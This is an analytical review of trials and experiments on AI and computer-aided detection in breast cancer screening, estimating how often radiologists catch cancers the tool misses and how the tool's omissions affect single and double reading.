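In a 2026 trial from Córdoba, Spain, radiologists did not read the examinations that AI rated low-risk. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. The AI system, Transpara, labelled 19,917 of 31,301 examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This design gave radiologists no chance to catch cancers in the unread examinations.

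The researchers could still count some of those cancers, because radiologists also double-read every examination without AI as part of the standard strategy. The standard strategy found 198 cancers and the AI strategy found 228. The standard strategy found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and 11 of those were in examinations that the AI had labelled normal. Most of the 11 were subtle.

The other 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with AI support but not recalled. Both the radiologists and the AI had therefore missed more than half of the cancers that only the standard strategy found.

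Nine of the 11 cancers were found on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin layers. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the reduction in workload for each kind of imaging, which implies that the AI labelled about 10,800 mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations as normal. Readers without AI therefore found cancer in about one in 5,400 of these mammograms and one in 1,000 of the tomosynthesis examinations.

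The Spanish mammogram figure is close to MASAI's one in 5,000, although in MASAI one radiologist read each low-scoring examination and could see the AI's score. The similarity does not suggest that seeing the score reduced detection in MASAI, but the Spanish figure is based on only two cancers.

Double-reading the examinations left unread under the AI strategy would have required 39,834 more readings. If the radiologists had found all 11 cancers, that would be one cancer for about every 3,600 readings. The AI strategy also recalled more women (5.5% compared with 4.8%), so follow-up tests would take up some of the time saved on reading.

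The 11 cancers are a minimum, because the count could not include any that the AI and the standard readers all missed. Interval cancers also could not show how safe the AI strategy would be on its own, because the standard readers had already recalled women whose cancers might otherwise have emerged later.

### A second reader who sees the first reader's marks

Two readers protect best against omissions when they decide independently. In Germany they did, but in the Swedish region where MASAI took place, the second reader normally sees the first reader's assessment. Sossavi and colleagues tested a version of this arrangement in Strasbourg, with either an AI tool or a radiologist as the first reader. The second reader made the final decision, without consensus or arbitration.

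Second readers recovered 20 of the 52 missed cancers and removed 193 of the first reader's 394 false alarms, so false alarms made up about 90% of the errors they corrected. Sossavi and colleagues say that false alarms were also the main reason second readers corrected the AI's errors more often than a person's. For example, second readers removed 63% of the AI's marks on harmless large calcifications, but only 21% of its marks on benign masses.

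The paper doesn't report how often second readers caught cancers that the AI missed, but its other figures limit what that rate could be. They imply that the AI was the first reader in 196 readings of a breast with cancer, and that second readers missed the cancer in 29 of these. In 13 of the 29, the AI had marked the cancer correctly and the second reader dismissed the mark, which leaves 16 readings in which both missed it.

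Calculating a catch rate from this requires the total number of readings in which the AI missed a cancer, and the paper's figures conflict on that total. The AI's reported sensitivity of 83.6% implies about 32 such readings, but the paper lists only eight cancers that the AI missed, which implies about 17.

| Basis for the estimate | AI's omissions caught | Human first readers' omissions caught |
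|---|---|---|
| AI sensitivity of 83.6% | 16 of 32 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Eight cancers missed by the AI | 1 of 17 (6%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |

Second readers caught either half of what the AI missed or almost none of it, depending on which figure is right. The experiment therefore cannot show whether they are better at catching what an AI misses than what a colleague misses.

The researchers also chose at random whether to tell second readers who had read the case first. When told, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when not told. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the increase to knowing that the first reader was an AI, although the comparison appears to include cases where the first reader was a person. The comparison also combines false alarms and omissions, so the extra corrections may have corrected mostly false alarms.

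Second readers' scepticism towards the AI lowered sensitivity. They dismissed 13 correct marks, all made by the AI. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did. Had second readers kept those 13 marks, sensitivity with the AI would have been about 92%. The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, which may have made its correct marks easier to dismiss.

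### The British trial of AI as second reader

A British trial called EDITH will test AI in a programme that normally uses two human readers. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast*, the trial will include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres and assign the reading method at random by clinic day. It will compare the usual two readers with two alternatives, one that replaces the second reader with AI and one that uses AI for triage.

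The Health Research Authority explains that when AI replaces the second reader, it looks for cancers the first reader may have missed. If the first reader finishes before seeing any AI results, the AI's failure to mark a cancer cannot influence that reading. That failure would then matter only if the first reader had also missed the cancer, but no second person would be there to find it.

The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* lists planned measurements including the number, size and type of cancers found, recalls, workload and interval cancers. If the three groups are equal in size and have the same interval cancer rate as MASAI's control group, each will have nearly 400 interval cancers, about four times as many as either group in MASAI. That would make it easier to detect a difference in missed cancers between one human reader supported by AI and two human readers. To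 tell how many of the missed cancers the AI had failed to flag, the researchers would also need its results for the women whose cancers emerged later.

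## Routine practice where one person reads

When only one radiologist reads each screening mammogram, as is usual in the United States, a cancer that both the radiologist and the tool miss will probably go undiagnosed until the woman's next screening or until she notices symptoms. Most of the evidence on single reading with a tool comes from the older CAD programs, which American radiologists widely adopted in the 2000s.

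### The rise of CAD in American practice

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

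In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of 43 facilities, seven of which used computer-aided detection (CAD), according to AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*. They found that CAD was associated with less accurate interpretation and no difference in how many invasive cancers radiologists detected. The main problem was extra false alarms.

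Fenton's group published two more studies, in 2011 and 2013. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, radiologists using CAD in the 2011 study recalled more healthy women without becoming more sensitive or finding invasive tumours at an earlier stage. The 2013 study, of women on Medicare, was more favourable. The ASCO Post reports that CAD helped radiologists find more early invasive cancers and more ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), but also led to more unnecessary tests.

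Other American data favoured CAD. *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* cites Matthew Gromet's 2008 study of 231,221 mammograms, about half of them read by one radiologist with CAD and the rest by two radiologists. Gromet found that CAD made a single reader more sensitive, with only a small increase in recalls.

These results all combine the cancers CAD marked with those it did not, so they leave open whether radiologists neglected the unmarked ones.

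### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues studied digital mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 facilities interpreted between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 of them with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 without it. Cancer registries supplied the diagnoses made within a year of each mammogram or before the next one.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
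| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

Across all the radiologists, CAD made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity, and they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations with or without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change this finding, so unfamiliarity with the software does not explain the lack of benefit.

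The most informative comparison comes from the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, because it largely removes differences in skill between those who use CAD and those who do not.

Lehman and colleagues give the loss of sensitivity in this group as an odds ratio of 0.53. The odds of detecting a cancer are the number detected divided by the number missed:

odds without CAD = 89.6 ÷ 10.4 = 8.6

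odds with CAD = 83.3 ÷ 16.7 = 5.0

The odds ratio is the odds of finding a cancer with CAD divided by the odds without it, and 1 would mean no difference. The raw figures give 5.0 ÷ 8.6, or 0.58. The published 0.53 comes from a model that compares each radiologist's readings with and without CAD and adjusts for the women's age, race and ethnicity, and time since their last mammogram. Radiologists missed about 17 in every 100 cancers with CAD and about 10 without it, so the ratio does not mean that they found only half as many with CAD.

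The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.97. For a radiologist who detects 89.6% of cancers without CAD, those limits imply a sensitivity of 71% and 89% with CAD, so the true loss could be severe or negligible. The interval is wide partly because the 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in the other examinations without CAD, they included about 226 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At the miss rate with CAD, they would have missed about 38, so the finding depends on a difference of about 14 cancers.

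A stricter threshold for recall would explain only about one of the six percentage points of lost sensitivity, based on the small rise in specificity and the bell-curve model used for the earlier reading experiments. For the rest of the loss, either the radiologists searched less well with CAD, or the cancers in the CAD group were harder to find.

The cancers in the mammograms read with CAD may well have been harder to detect. Many of these radiologists used CAD at one site and worked without it at another, and the two sites may have served different women. The within-radiologist model did not adjust for breast density, which can hide tumours. Density was missing from the records of 40% of all examinations without CAD. Lehman and colleagues also acknowledge that radiologists may have preferred to use CAD for difficult mammograms, and they advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis.

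Lehman suggested in Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) that radiologists may depend too much on CAD and "ignore suspicious lesions if they are not marked". In an earlier reading experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, which supports her explanation.

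Her data can't be used to test the idea, because the registries recorded whether a radiologist had used CAD but not what CAD had marked. The loss may also be too large to come from unmarked cancers alone. Suppose CAD marked 80% of the cancers. To lower overall sensitivity by 6.3 points, detection of the other 20% would have to fall by about 32 points, as much as in the eye-tracking experiment with the largest loss. If CAD also raised detection of the marked cancers by 5 points, detection of the unmarked ones would have to fall by about 52 points. Unmarked cancers may well have contributed to the loss, but a difference between the two groups of women, or chance, probably did too.

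### One reader with CAD against two readers

A British trial called CADET II did record the marks. According to *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), researchers recruited 31,057 women at three English centres to test whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. Nearly all the women had their films read both ways. Among them, one reader with CAD found 198 of the 227 cancers and two readers found 199. The single reader recalled slightly more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

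*Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, found four studies that made this comparison and judged three of them low quality. It used only CADET II in its final assessment of the evidence.

The near tie conceals different strengths. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* reports that CAD marked 80% of the cancers. Only the two readers recalled 29 of them, and CAD had correctly marked 68% of those. Only the reader with CAD recalled another 28, of which CAD had apparently marked 84%. These percentages imply the following approximate counts:

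| | Cancers CAD marked (182) | Cancers CAD left unmarked (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by one reader with CAD | 162 (89%) | 36 (80%) |
| Found by two readers without CAD | 158 (87%) | 41 (91%) |

One reader with CAD did about as well as two readers on the cancers that CAD marked, but somewhat worse on the ones it didn't mark. The lack of a second reader could alone explain that gap of about five cancers. Because no single reader worked without CAD, the trial cannot show whether the missing marks made the reader more likely to miss them.

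The 80% catch rate is also uncertain. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* describes a later analysis of 201 cancers for which the researchers knew what CAD had marked. Its counts by lesion type suggest that CAD marked 176 and left 25 unmarked. The reader ignored 16 correct marks, so at most 13 of that reader's 29 misses were unmarked cancers, and the reader caught at least 12 of the 25 (48%). If 68% of the misses in this set had correct marks too, the catch rate would be about 70%.

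Both estimates leave out cancers that neither reading method found. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) explains that the trial's sensitivities are too high because the data on interval cancers were incomplete. The trial's researchers point out that these cancers do not change the difference between the two methods, since both missed them. Visible cancers that CAD did not mark would lower the single reader's catch rate, however. If 20 of them had emerged later, the reader would have caught 36 of 65, or 55%.

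CAD had correctly marked most of the cancers that the single reader missed. In the first analysis, it marked about 20 and failed to mark nine. False marks probably encouraged readers to dismiss true ones. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on an optimistic view of CAD, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer it helped find.

Cancers that appear as parenchymal deformities, which are distortions in the pattern of breast tissue, often without a central mass, show how easily researchers could blame CAD's failure to mark a cancer for a miss that had another cause. *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading* reports that CAD marked only half of these cancers. *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* (Yee, 2010) reports that two readers found 13 of the 14, while one reader with CAD found seven. Yee attributes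 the shortfall to CAD's difficulty in marking such lesions.

But the later analysis found that the reader with CAD had ignored four of the seven deformities that CAD marked. The reader's other three misses were therefore among the seven it left unmarked. The numbers are tiny, but they don't suggest that the reader missed deformities because CAD had not marked them. These cancers may just be hard for one person to recognize, with or without a mark.

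### Deep-learning tools in American practices

Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, followed the introduction of a deep-learning tool at 109 American sites. Seven of the nine researchers work for or own shares in DeepHealth, which makes the tool, and the other two consult for it. One of the consultants, Diana Buist, also co-wrote the 2015 study critical of CAD.

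The study compares 370,692 examinations from before the tool was introduced with 208,891 from after. The same 96 radiologists worked in both periods and had an older CAD program throughout. Cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 examinations, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%.

The radiologist saw an overall level of suspicion, from minimal to high, and boxes around suspicious areas. If an examination scored above a set threshold but the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast-imaging specialist reviewed the examination and could ask the radiologist to reconsider. Specialists reviewed 8% of all examinations this way.

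This second review protects against a radiologist's misses only when the AI has flagged the examination. When the AI scores a cancer low, the first radiologist is the only reader. The published increase reflects both the tool's display and the specialist review, so it does not show how well a radiologist would do with the display alone.

Louis and colleagues did not have enough follow-up to count interval cancers or false negatives, so they could not calculate a catch rate. They used the AI to score the detected cancers from both periods, and their distribution across the four levels of suspicion did not change. This is modestly reassuring, because if radiologists had started to overlook cancers with low scores, those cancers should have made up a smaller share of the cancers detected.

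How reassuring this is depends on how many cancers had low scores. If 5% of the cancers found before the tool arrived had low scores (85 of 1,702), radiologists would have found about 48 such cancers in the second period at the same detection rate, and a 40% fall would have left about 29. Their share would then have dropped from 5% to 2.5%, which should have been visible. If only 1% had low scores, the same fall would mean finding about six instead of ten, which could easily go unnoticed.

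The American study of Transpara scores described earlier comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Thirteen women with low-scoring examinations had cancer, and the published detection rate implies that radiologists found about seven of these cancers at screening (54%). With 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 81%. Some of the other six cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram, and the study has no rate for radiologists reading without AI to compare with. The single-read group in the Swedish MASAI trial also lacks this comparison.

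### Why ordinary records rarely give a catch rate

The 2015 study covered more than 600,000 examinations, but its records lacked the CAD marks, so nobody could tell which of the 456 missed cancers CAD had flagged.

Even in CADET II, a trial designed to test CAD, the later analysis had the software's marks for only 201 of the 227 cancers. Running the software again years later may not recover the original marks, since a newer version or a different threshold can flag different places.

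Incomplete follow-up can make a catch rate look too high, because the cancers a radiologist catches are already in the hospital's records, while those the radiologist misses may be diagnosed elsewhere. Suppose the tool misses 40 visible cancers and the radiologist catches 20 of them. If the hospital learns of only eight of the other 20, it will calculate a catch rate of 20 out of 28, or 71%, when the true rate is 50%.

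The usual definition of an error also leaves out what the tool marked. Lehman and colleagues, following standard practice, counted an examination as a false negative if the radiologist's assessment was negative and the woman was diagnosed with cancer within the follow-up period. This is a sensible measure of the final decision, but it doesn't distinguish between cancers the tool marked and the radiologist dismissed, and cancers the tool didn't mark. A hospital that reviews errors this way may send the radiologist for more training when it should tell all its radiologists about a kind of tumour the tool tends to miss.

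### What a hospital would need to record

To calculate its own catch rate, a hospital would need to link the tool's output, the reader's decision and the patient's eventual diagnosis for each examination:

| Data | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| The tool's scores and marks for every examination, including those with no marks | To identify omissions |
| The software version and threshold in use that day | To know what the tool would have flagged |
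| Whether and when the reader opened the tool's output | To separate aided from unaided reading |
| The reader's decision and the location of any suspicious finding | To avoid counting a recall for the wrong spot as a catch |
| Later diagnoses, including those made at other hospitals | To count the cancers that the reader and the tool both missed |
| A review of the original images for each missed cancer | To exclude cancers that nobody could have seen |

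The reviewers should see the missed cancers mixed with healthy examinations, so that hindsight does not make faint signs look obvious.

These records show how often radiologists using the tool catch the cancers it misses. To learn whether the tool causes misses, the hospital also needs to know how often they catch such cancers without it. It could run the tool on examinations from before its introduction and count how many of the cancers the tool misses had been found by radiologists. Louis and colleagues did part of this by scoring cancers detected earlier, but a hospital would have to score the missed ones as well. Staff and equipment may have changed since those examinations, so it would be fairer to hide the tool's output on randomly chosen days and compare those readings with the aided readings from the same months. The women screened on those days would lose any benefit the tool brings.

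Few hospitals could get a precise answer alone. A hospital that screens 40,000 women a year, with six cancers per 1,000, would see about 240 cancers, and a tool with 86% sensitivity would miss about 34 of them. If the radiologists caught 20 of the 34, the catch rate would be 59%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 75%. By the earlier estimate, detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes about 95 omissions in each group, so a hospital that hid the output on half its days would need nearly six years. Six such hospitals could get enough omissions in one year by pooling their records, although they would still have to wait for the missed cancers to be diagnosed.

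## What carries over from the studies to a reader working alone

The published evidence differs in two ways from the situation of a radiologist who reads mammograms alone with an AI tool. Some of it comes from experiments rather than ordinary clinics, and some comes from screening programmes in which two readers check each mammogram. Most reading experiments measured individual readers, so the second difference mainly affects how well the results of screening programmes apply to someone working alone.

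### When cancer is rare

In most of the mammography experiments, between a quarter and two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and his colleagues varied how often a target appeared. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Wolfe's explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they report a target.

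Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working breast clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary reading lists under fictitious names, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of examinations. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. Six of the 14 later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

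Evans and colleagues could not change how common cancer was without also changing the setting, so workload or interruptions may have contributed to the gap. They doubt that radiologists tried harder in the laboratory, because the cases in the clinic seemed to be real patients. Radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women in the clinic (20% versus 27%), although that difference could be due to chance. Under the bell-curve model used for the earlier experiments, a threshold strict enough to explain that drop would raise the share of missed cancers from 12% to only about 17%. Most of the gap would then come from a poorer search or something else about the clinic.

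*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) found no such gap. Radiologists detected 72% to 83% of the cancers in five test sets. The radiologists who originally read the same examinations in practice, mostly different people, had detected 73% to 83%. But cancer made up at most 28% of these sets, and the radiologists viewed digitized films on personal computers, which may have lowered their test scores.

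Miglioretti and colleagues also cite an experiment with chest images in which disease frequency did not change the area under the ROC curve. That area doesn't depend on the threshold a reader chooses, so readers could still have missed more disease when it was rare. The tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is well established in laboratory volunteers but less certain in radiologists.

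### Rare cancers without a prompt

Rarity can lower both a reader's unaided rate and the catch rate, so it may or may not increase the loss a tool causes. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) tested lay people on mammograms with a mass pasted in. Participants looked for one kind of cancer in some experiments and for a variety of masses, some benign, in others. Each task had one experiment without CAD and another with simulated CAD boxes.

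| Share of cancers missed | Cancer common | Cancer rare |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of cancer, no CAD | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| One kind of cancer, CAD marked it | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| One kind of cancer, CAD marked nothing | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| Varied masses, no CAD | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Varied masses, CAD marked it | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Varied masses, CAD marked nothing | 13.5% | 16.3% |

When the images contained only one kind of cancer, participants with CAD missed more of the cancers it left unmarked than participants without CAD did. The difference was 1 percentage point when half of the images contained a cancer and nearly 16 points when 2% did. With varied masses, this difference disappeared when cancer was rare, and participants with CAD missed slightly fewer of the unmarked cancers. They may have been more willing to report a mass, since they raised false alarms on 32% of unmarked healthy images, while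 participants without CAD did so on 13% of healthy images.

Correct marks also helped more when cancer was rare. In the task with varied masses, they reduced misses by 17 points, compared with 6 when cancer was common. A test set with many cancers may therefore understate both the gain on flagged cancers and the loss on omitted ones. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effects in a clinic, because the participants had no medical training and usually answered within a second or two.

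### Test scores and clinical accuracy

A radiologist who does well in a reading test does not necessarily do well in practice. *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques* (Rutter, 2000) reports a comparison by Rutter and Stephen Taplin. Twenty-seven radiologists read 113 test mammograms, 30 from women with cancer, and the researchers compared the results with the radiologists' routine readings. Sensitivity in the test was almost unrelated to sensitivity in practice (a correlation of −0.10), while specificity was moderately correlated (0.45).

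Luck probably accounts for much of the mismatch in sensitivity. In clinical practice, these radiologists had read mammograms from an average of only 15 women with cancer, so one more detection would raise a typical reader's sensitivity by nearly 7 points. Miglioretti and colleagues had more data, an average of 26 cancers per radiologist over three years, but a radiologist who truly detects 87% of cancers could still score anywhere from about 73% to 100% on 26 of them. The correlation for sensitivity was 0.15 across all five test sets. In the two sets whose cancers were few and more difficult, it reached 0.46 when the researchers counted every case that experts would have recalled.

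A hospital can't use a radiologist's test results to predict how many of a tool's omissions that radiologist will catch in practice. The tool's average effect could still carry over. For example, a missing prompt could lower every reader's detection by 20 points both in the test and in practice, even if the readers ranked quite differently in the two settings.

### Other differences between a test and a clinic

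A tool's omissions are much rarer in a clinic than in a test, which probably lowers the catch rate. In Kunar and colleagues' experiment with one kind of cancer, about one unmarked image in five contained a cancer when cancer was common, and about one in 190 when it was rare. In ordinary screening, fewer than one unmarked image in 1,000 can contain a cancer. The experiment changed the frequency of cancers and omissions together, so it can't show how much each affected the catch rate.

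Long experience with a good tool probably lowers the catch rate too, but direct evidence is scarce. Taib and colleagues studied readers who were new to AI, and Lehman and colleagues found that their results for CAD did not change when they excluded each radiologist's first year of using it.

Time pressure would be expected to have the same effect, because searching an unmarked image is the easiest part of the work to cut short, but the evidence from pathology is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, hurried pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight but did not abandon correct judgements more often.

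Real consequences could make readers more or less likely to catch what the tool misses. A radiologist who fears missing a cancer may search harder and recall more women, while one under pressure to keep recalls down may dismiss a doubtful shadow that the tool has not marked.

Earlier images and the patient's history should help readers catch more of what the tool misses. An earlier mammogram can show that a faint shadow is new, and a woman who reports a lump gives the reader a place to look, regardless of what the tool has marked. Miglioretti and colleagues cite a study of ten radiologists whose test results agreed well with their clinical results when they had comparison images. Patterson and Kunar (2024) acknowledge in *The message matters* that their participants had no earlier images and could not control the display, which may have affected how much they relied on CAD.

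### One reader and 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have cancer, and the tool misses 14% of the cancers, or 8.4. A single reader who catches 60% of those missed cancers leaves 3.4 undetected. If the lack of a prompt lowers the reader's catch rate to 40%, 5.0 go undetected. The tool then causes about 1.7 extra misses, or one for every 6,000 women screened.

The tool flags the other 51.6 cancers, and the reader's detection rate on those must rise by 3.3 percentage points to make up for the loss. A rise of 5 points would add 2.6 cancers, for a net gain of 0.9. A rise of 2 points would add 1.0, for a net loss of about 0.6. Experiments have found gains both above and below the break-even point. In the study by Ueda and colleagues, readers' detection rate for lung cancers that the tool flagged rose by 17 points. In the British CAD trial, when the tool correctly prompted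 a feature, readers judged it suspicious only 2 points more often.

Writing for AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts Taib and colleagues' result with a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. He suggests that the results differ because of who was reading with the AI. A simpler explanation is that Taib and colleagues' figure covers only cancers the tool missed, whereas a detection rate covers all cancers, most of which a good tool flags.

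### A second reader who sees the same unmarked image

If a second reader recovered 38% of the first reader's misses, as in the Strasbourg experiment, the 5.0 undetected cancers would fall to 3.1. This estimate is probably optimistic. The first reader in Strasbourg was either an AI tool or a person, but here both have already missed the remaining cancers, so these are likely to be harder to see.

The benefit also depends on how far the two readers miss the same cancers. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of the tool's omissions that each reader misses, and let m be the smaller of the two. Then:

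share that both miss = m₁m₂ + r × (m − m₁m₂)

Here r is 0 if the readers' misses are unrelated and 1 if they overlap completely. The table shows how many of the 8.4 cancers go undetected, assuming a reader catches 40% of them when the tool's output is visible and 60% when it is hidden.

| Readers | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with the output visible | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Two, both with the output visible | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
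| Two, one with the output visible | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Two, both with the output hidden | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

If both readers see the tool's output, the second reader reduces the total number of missed cancers but not the number missed because of the tool. That number is still 1.7, the difference between the second and fourth rows, though with other catch rates it could be somewhat higher or lower than for one reader. Hiding the output from one of the two readers would reduce it to 0.7 or less.

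Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment gives some idea of r. Readers using CAD recalled 21% of the women whose cancers CAD had left unmarked, so a second reader would recover 21% of the first reader's misses if the two readers' misses were unrelated. But most of the correct recalls were for the same two of the nine cancers. The published counts imply that a second reader would recover at most about 13%, which makes r at least 0.4. The overlap need not come from shared reliance on CAD, since some cancers are hard for everyone.

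A reader working alone also loses some protection against missing cancers when cancers are rare. Kunar cites research in which two people who read the same mammogram independently missed fewer of these cancers because the pair was less reluctant to report one.

### Whether experiments exaggerate the loss

There is a good case that experiments exaggerate the harm. The tool in Taib and colleagues' experiment missed 35% of the cancers, so a 32-point fall in detection of those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 11 points. With a tool that misses 14%, the same fall would lower it by 4.5 points. Most of the cancers it missed in the experiment were also visible to the experiment's readers, unlike many that tools miss in practice. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI in real screening found more cancers, with no sign of a rise in interval cancers.

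Experiments may instead understate how many of a tool's omissions readers miss. Frequent tool errors, and knowing that researchers will check every answer, may keep readers more alert than they would be in a clinic. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory. In Lehman and colleagues' study, 107 radiologists had lower sensitivity with CAD than without it, which is consistent with a substantial loss in routine practice.

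A test set with an unusually high share of cases the AI tool missed exaggerates the harm per woman screened, but researchers can correct for that by using the tool's miss rate in practice. Such a test set doesn't necessarily exaggerate the share of those cases that readers also miss, and may even reduce it.

It is harder to know how many of the tool's omissions readers miss because of the tool. Suppose clinical conditions lowered the rate at which readers catch these findings from 60% to 45% without the tool, and from 40% to 25% with it. Readers would miss many more of the tool's omissions, but the loss caused by the tool would still be 20 percentage points.

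Evans and colleagues' method could help settle the dispute. A screening practice could add cancers the tool is known to have missed to its ordinary reading lists and hide the tool's output for a random half of them. At the study's pace of 50 cancers in nine months, one practice would need nearly three years to include the roughly 190 missed cancers required to detect a fall from 60% to 40% in the share readers catch. Evans and colleagues' study used CAD marks, but its main results combine marked and unmarked cancers.

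### Results that transfer to a solo reader

The direction of the main finding also applies to a reader working alone. In experiments with several products and more than one kind of image, readers using a tool detected fewer of the cancers it had missed than unaided readers did, and working alone would not prevent this.

An explicit all-clear also seems likely to be riskier for any reader than no mark. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, non-radiologists looking for cancers in mammograms missed more when every image carried a short text message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent", than when messages appeared only for suspected cancers. The gap in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was also wider. No group worked without messages, so the experiments can't show how many misses either display caused.

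The benefit of searching before seeing the tool's output probably carries over too. In one of Kunar's experiments, 20 lay participants looked for cancers in mammograms, a tenth of which contained one. They missed fewer cancers when they answered before the CAD boxes appeared than when the boxes were there from the start, especially if a box was in the wrong place. But Kunar also cites eye-tracking research in which people who knew that CAD would follow covered less of the image in their first search than people without CAD, and a reader working alone has no colleague to make up for a hasty first search.

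Few of the studies' figures apply unchanged to a reader working alone. A tool's miss rate does, provided that the hospital uses the same version and threshold on similar machines and screens similar women. In MASAI, one radiologist read each low-scoring examination, and six cancers were found among 30,464 of them. That is a fair guide to how rarely a solo reader using that tool in a similar programme would find cancer in a low-scoring examination. The drop in readers' detection of cancers that the tool fails to mark is much less certain. A drop of 20 percentage points is a reasonable assumption for planning, but the experiments are consistent with anything from almost no drop to about 30 points.

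Other results do not apply to a solo reader at all. MASAI's overall sensitivity of 80.5% is one example, because two radiologists read the examinations that contained 208 of the 244 cancers in its interim report. The share of unflagged images that contain cancer in a test set does not apply either, because it can be more than 100 times the share in ordinary screening, by the earlier Bayes calculation.
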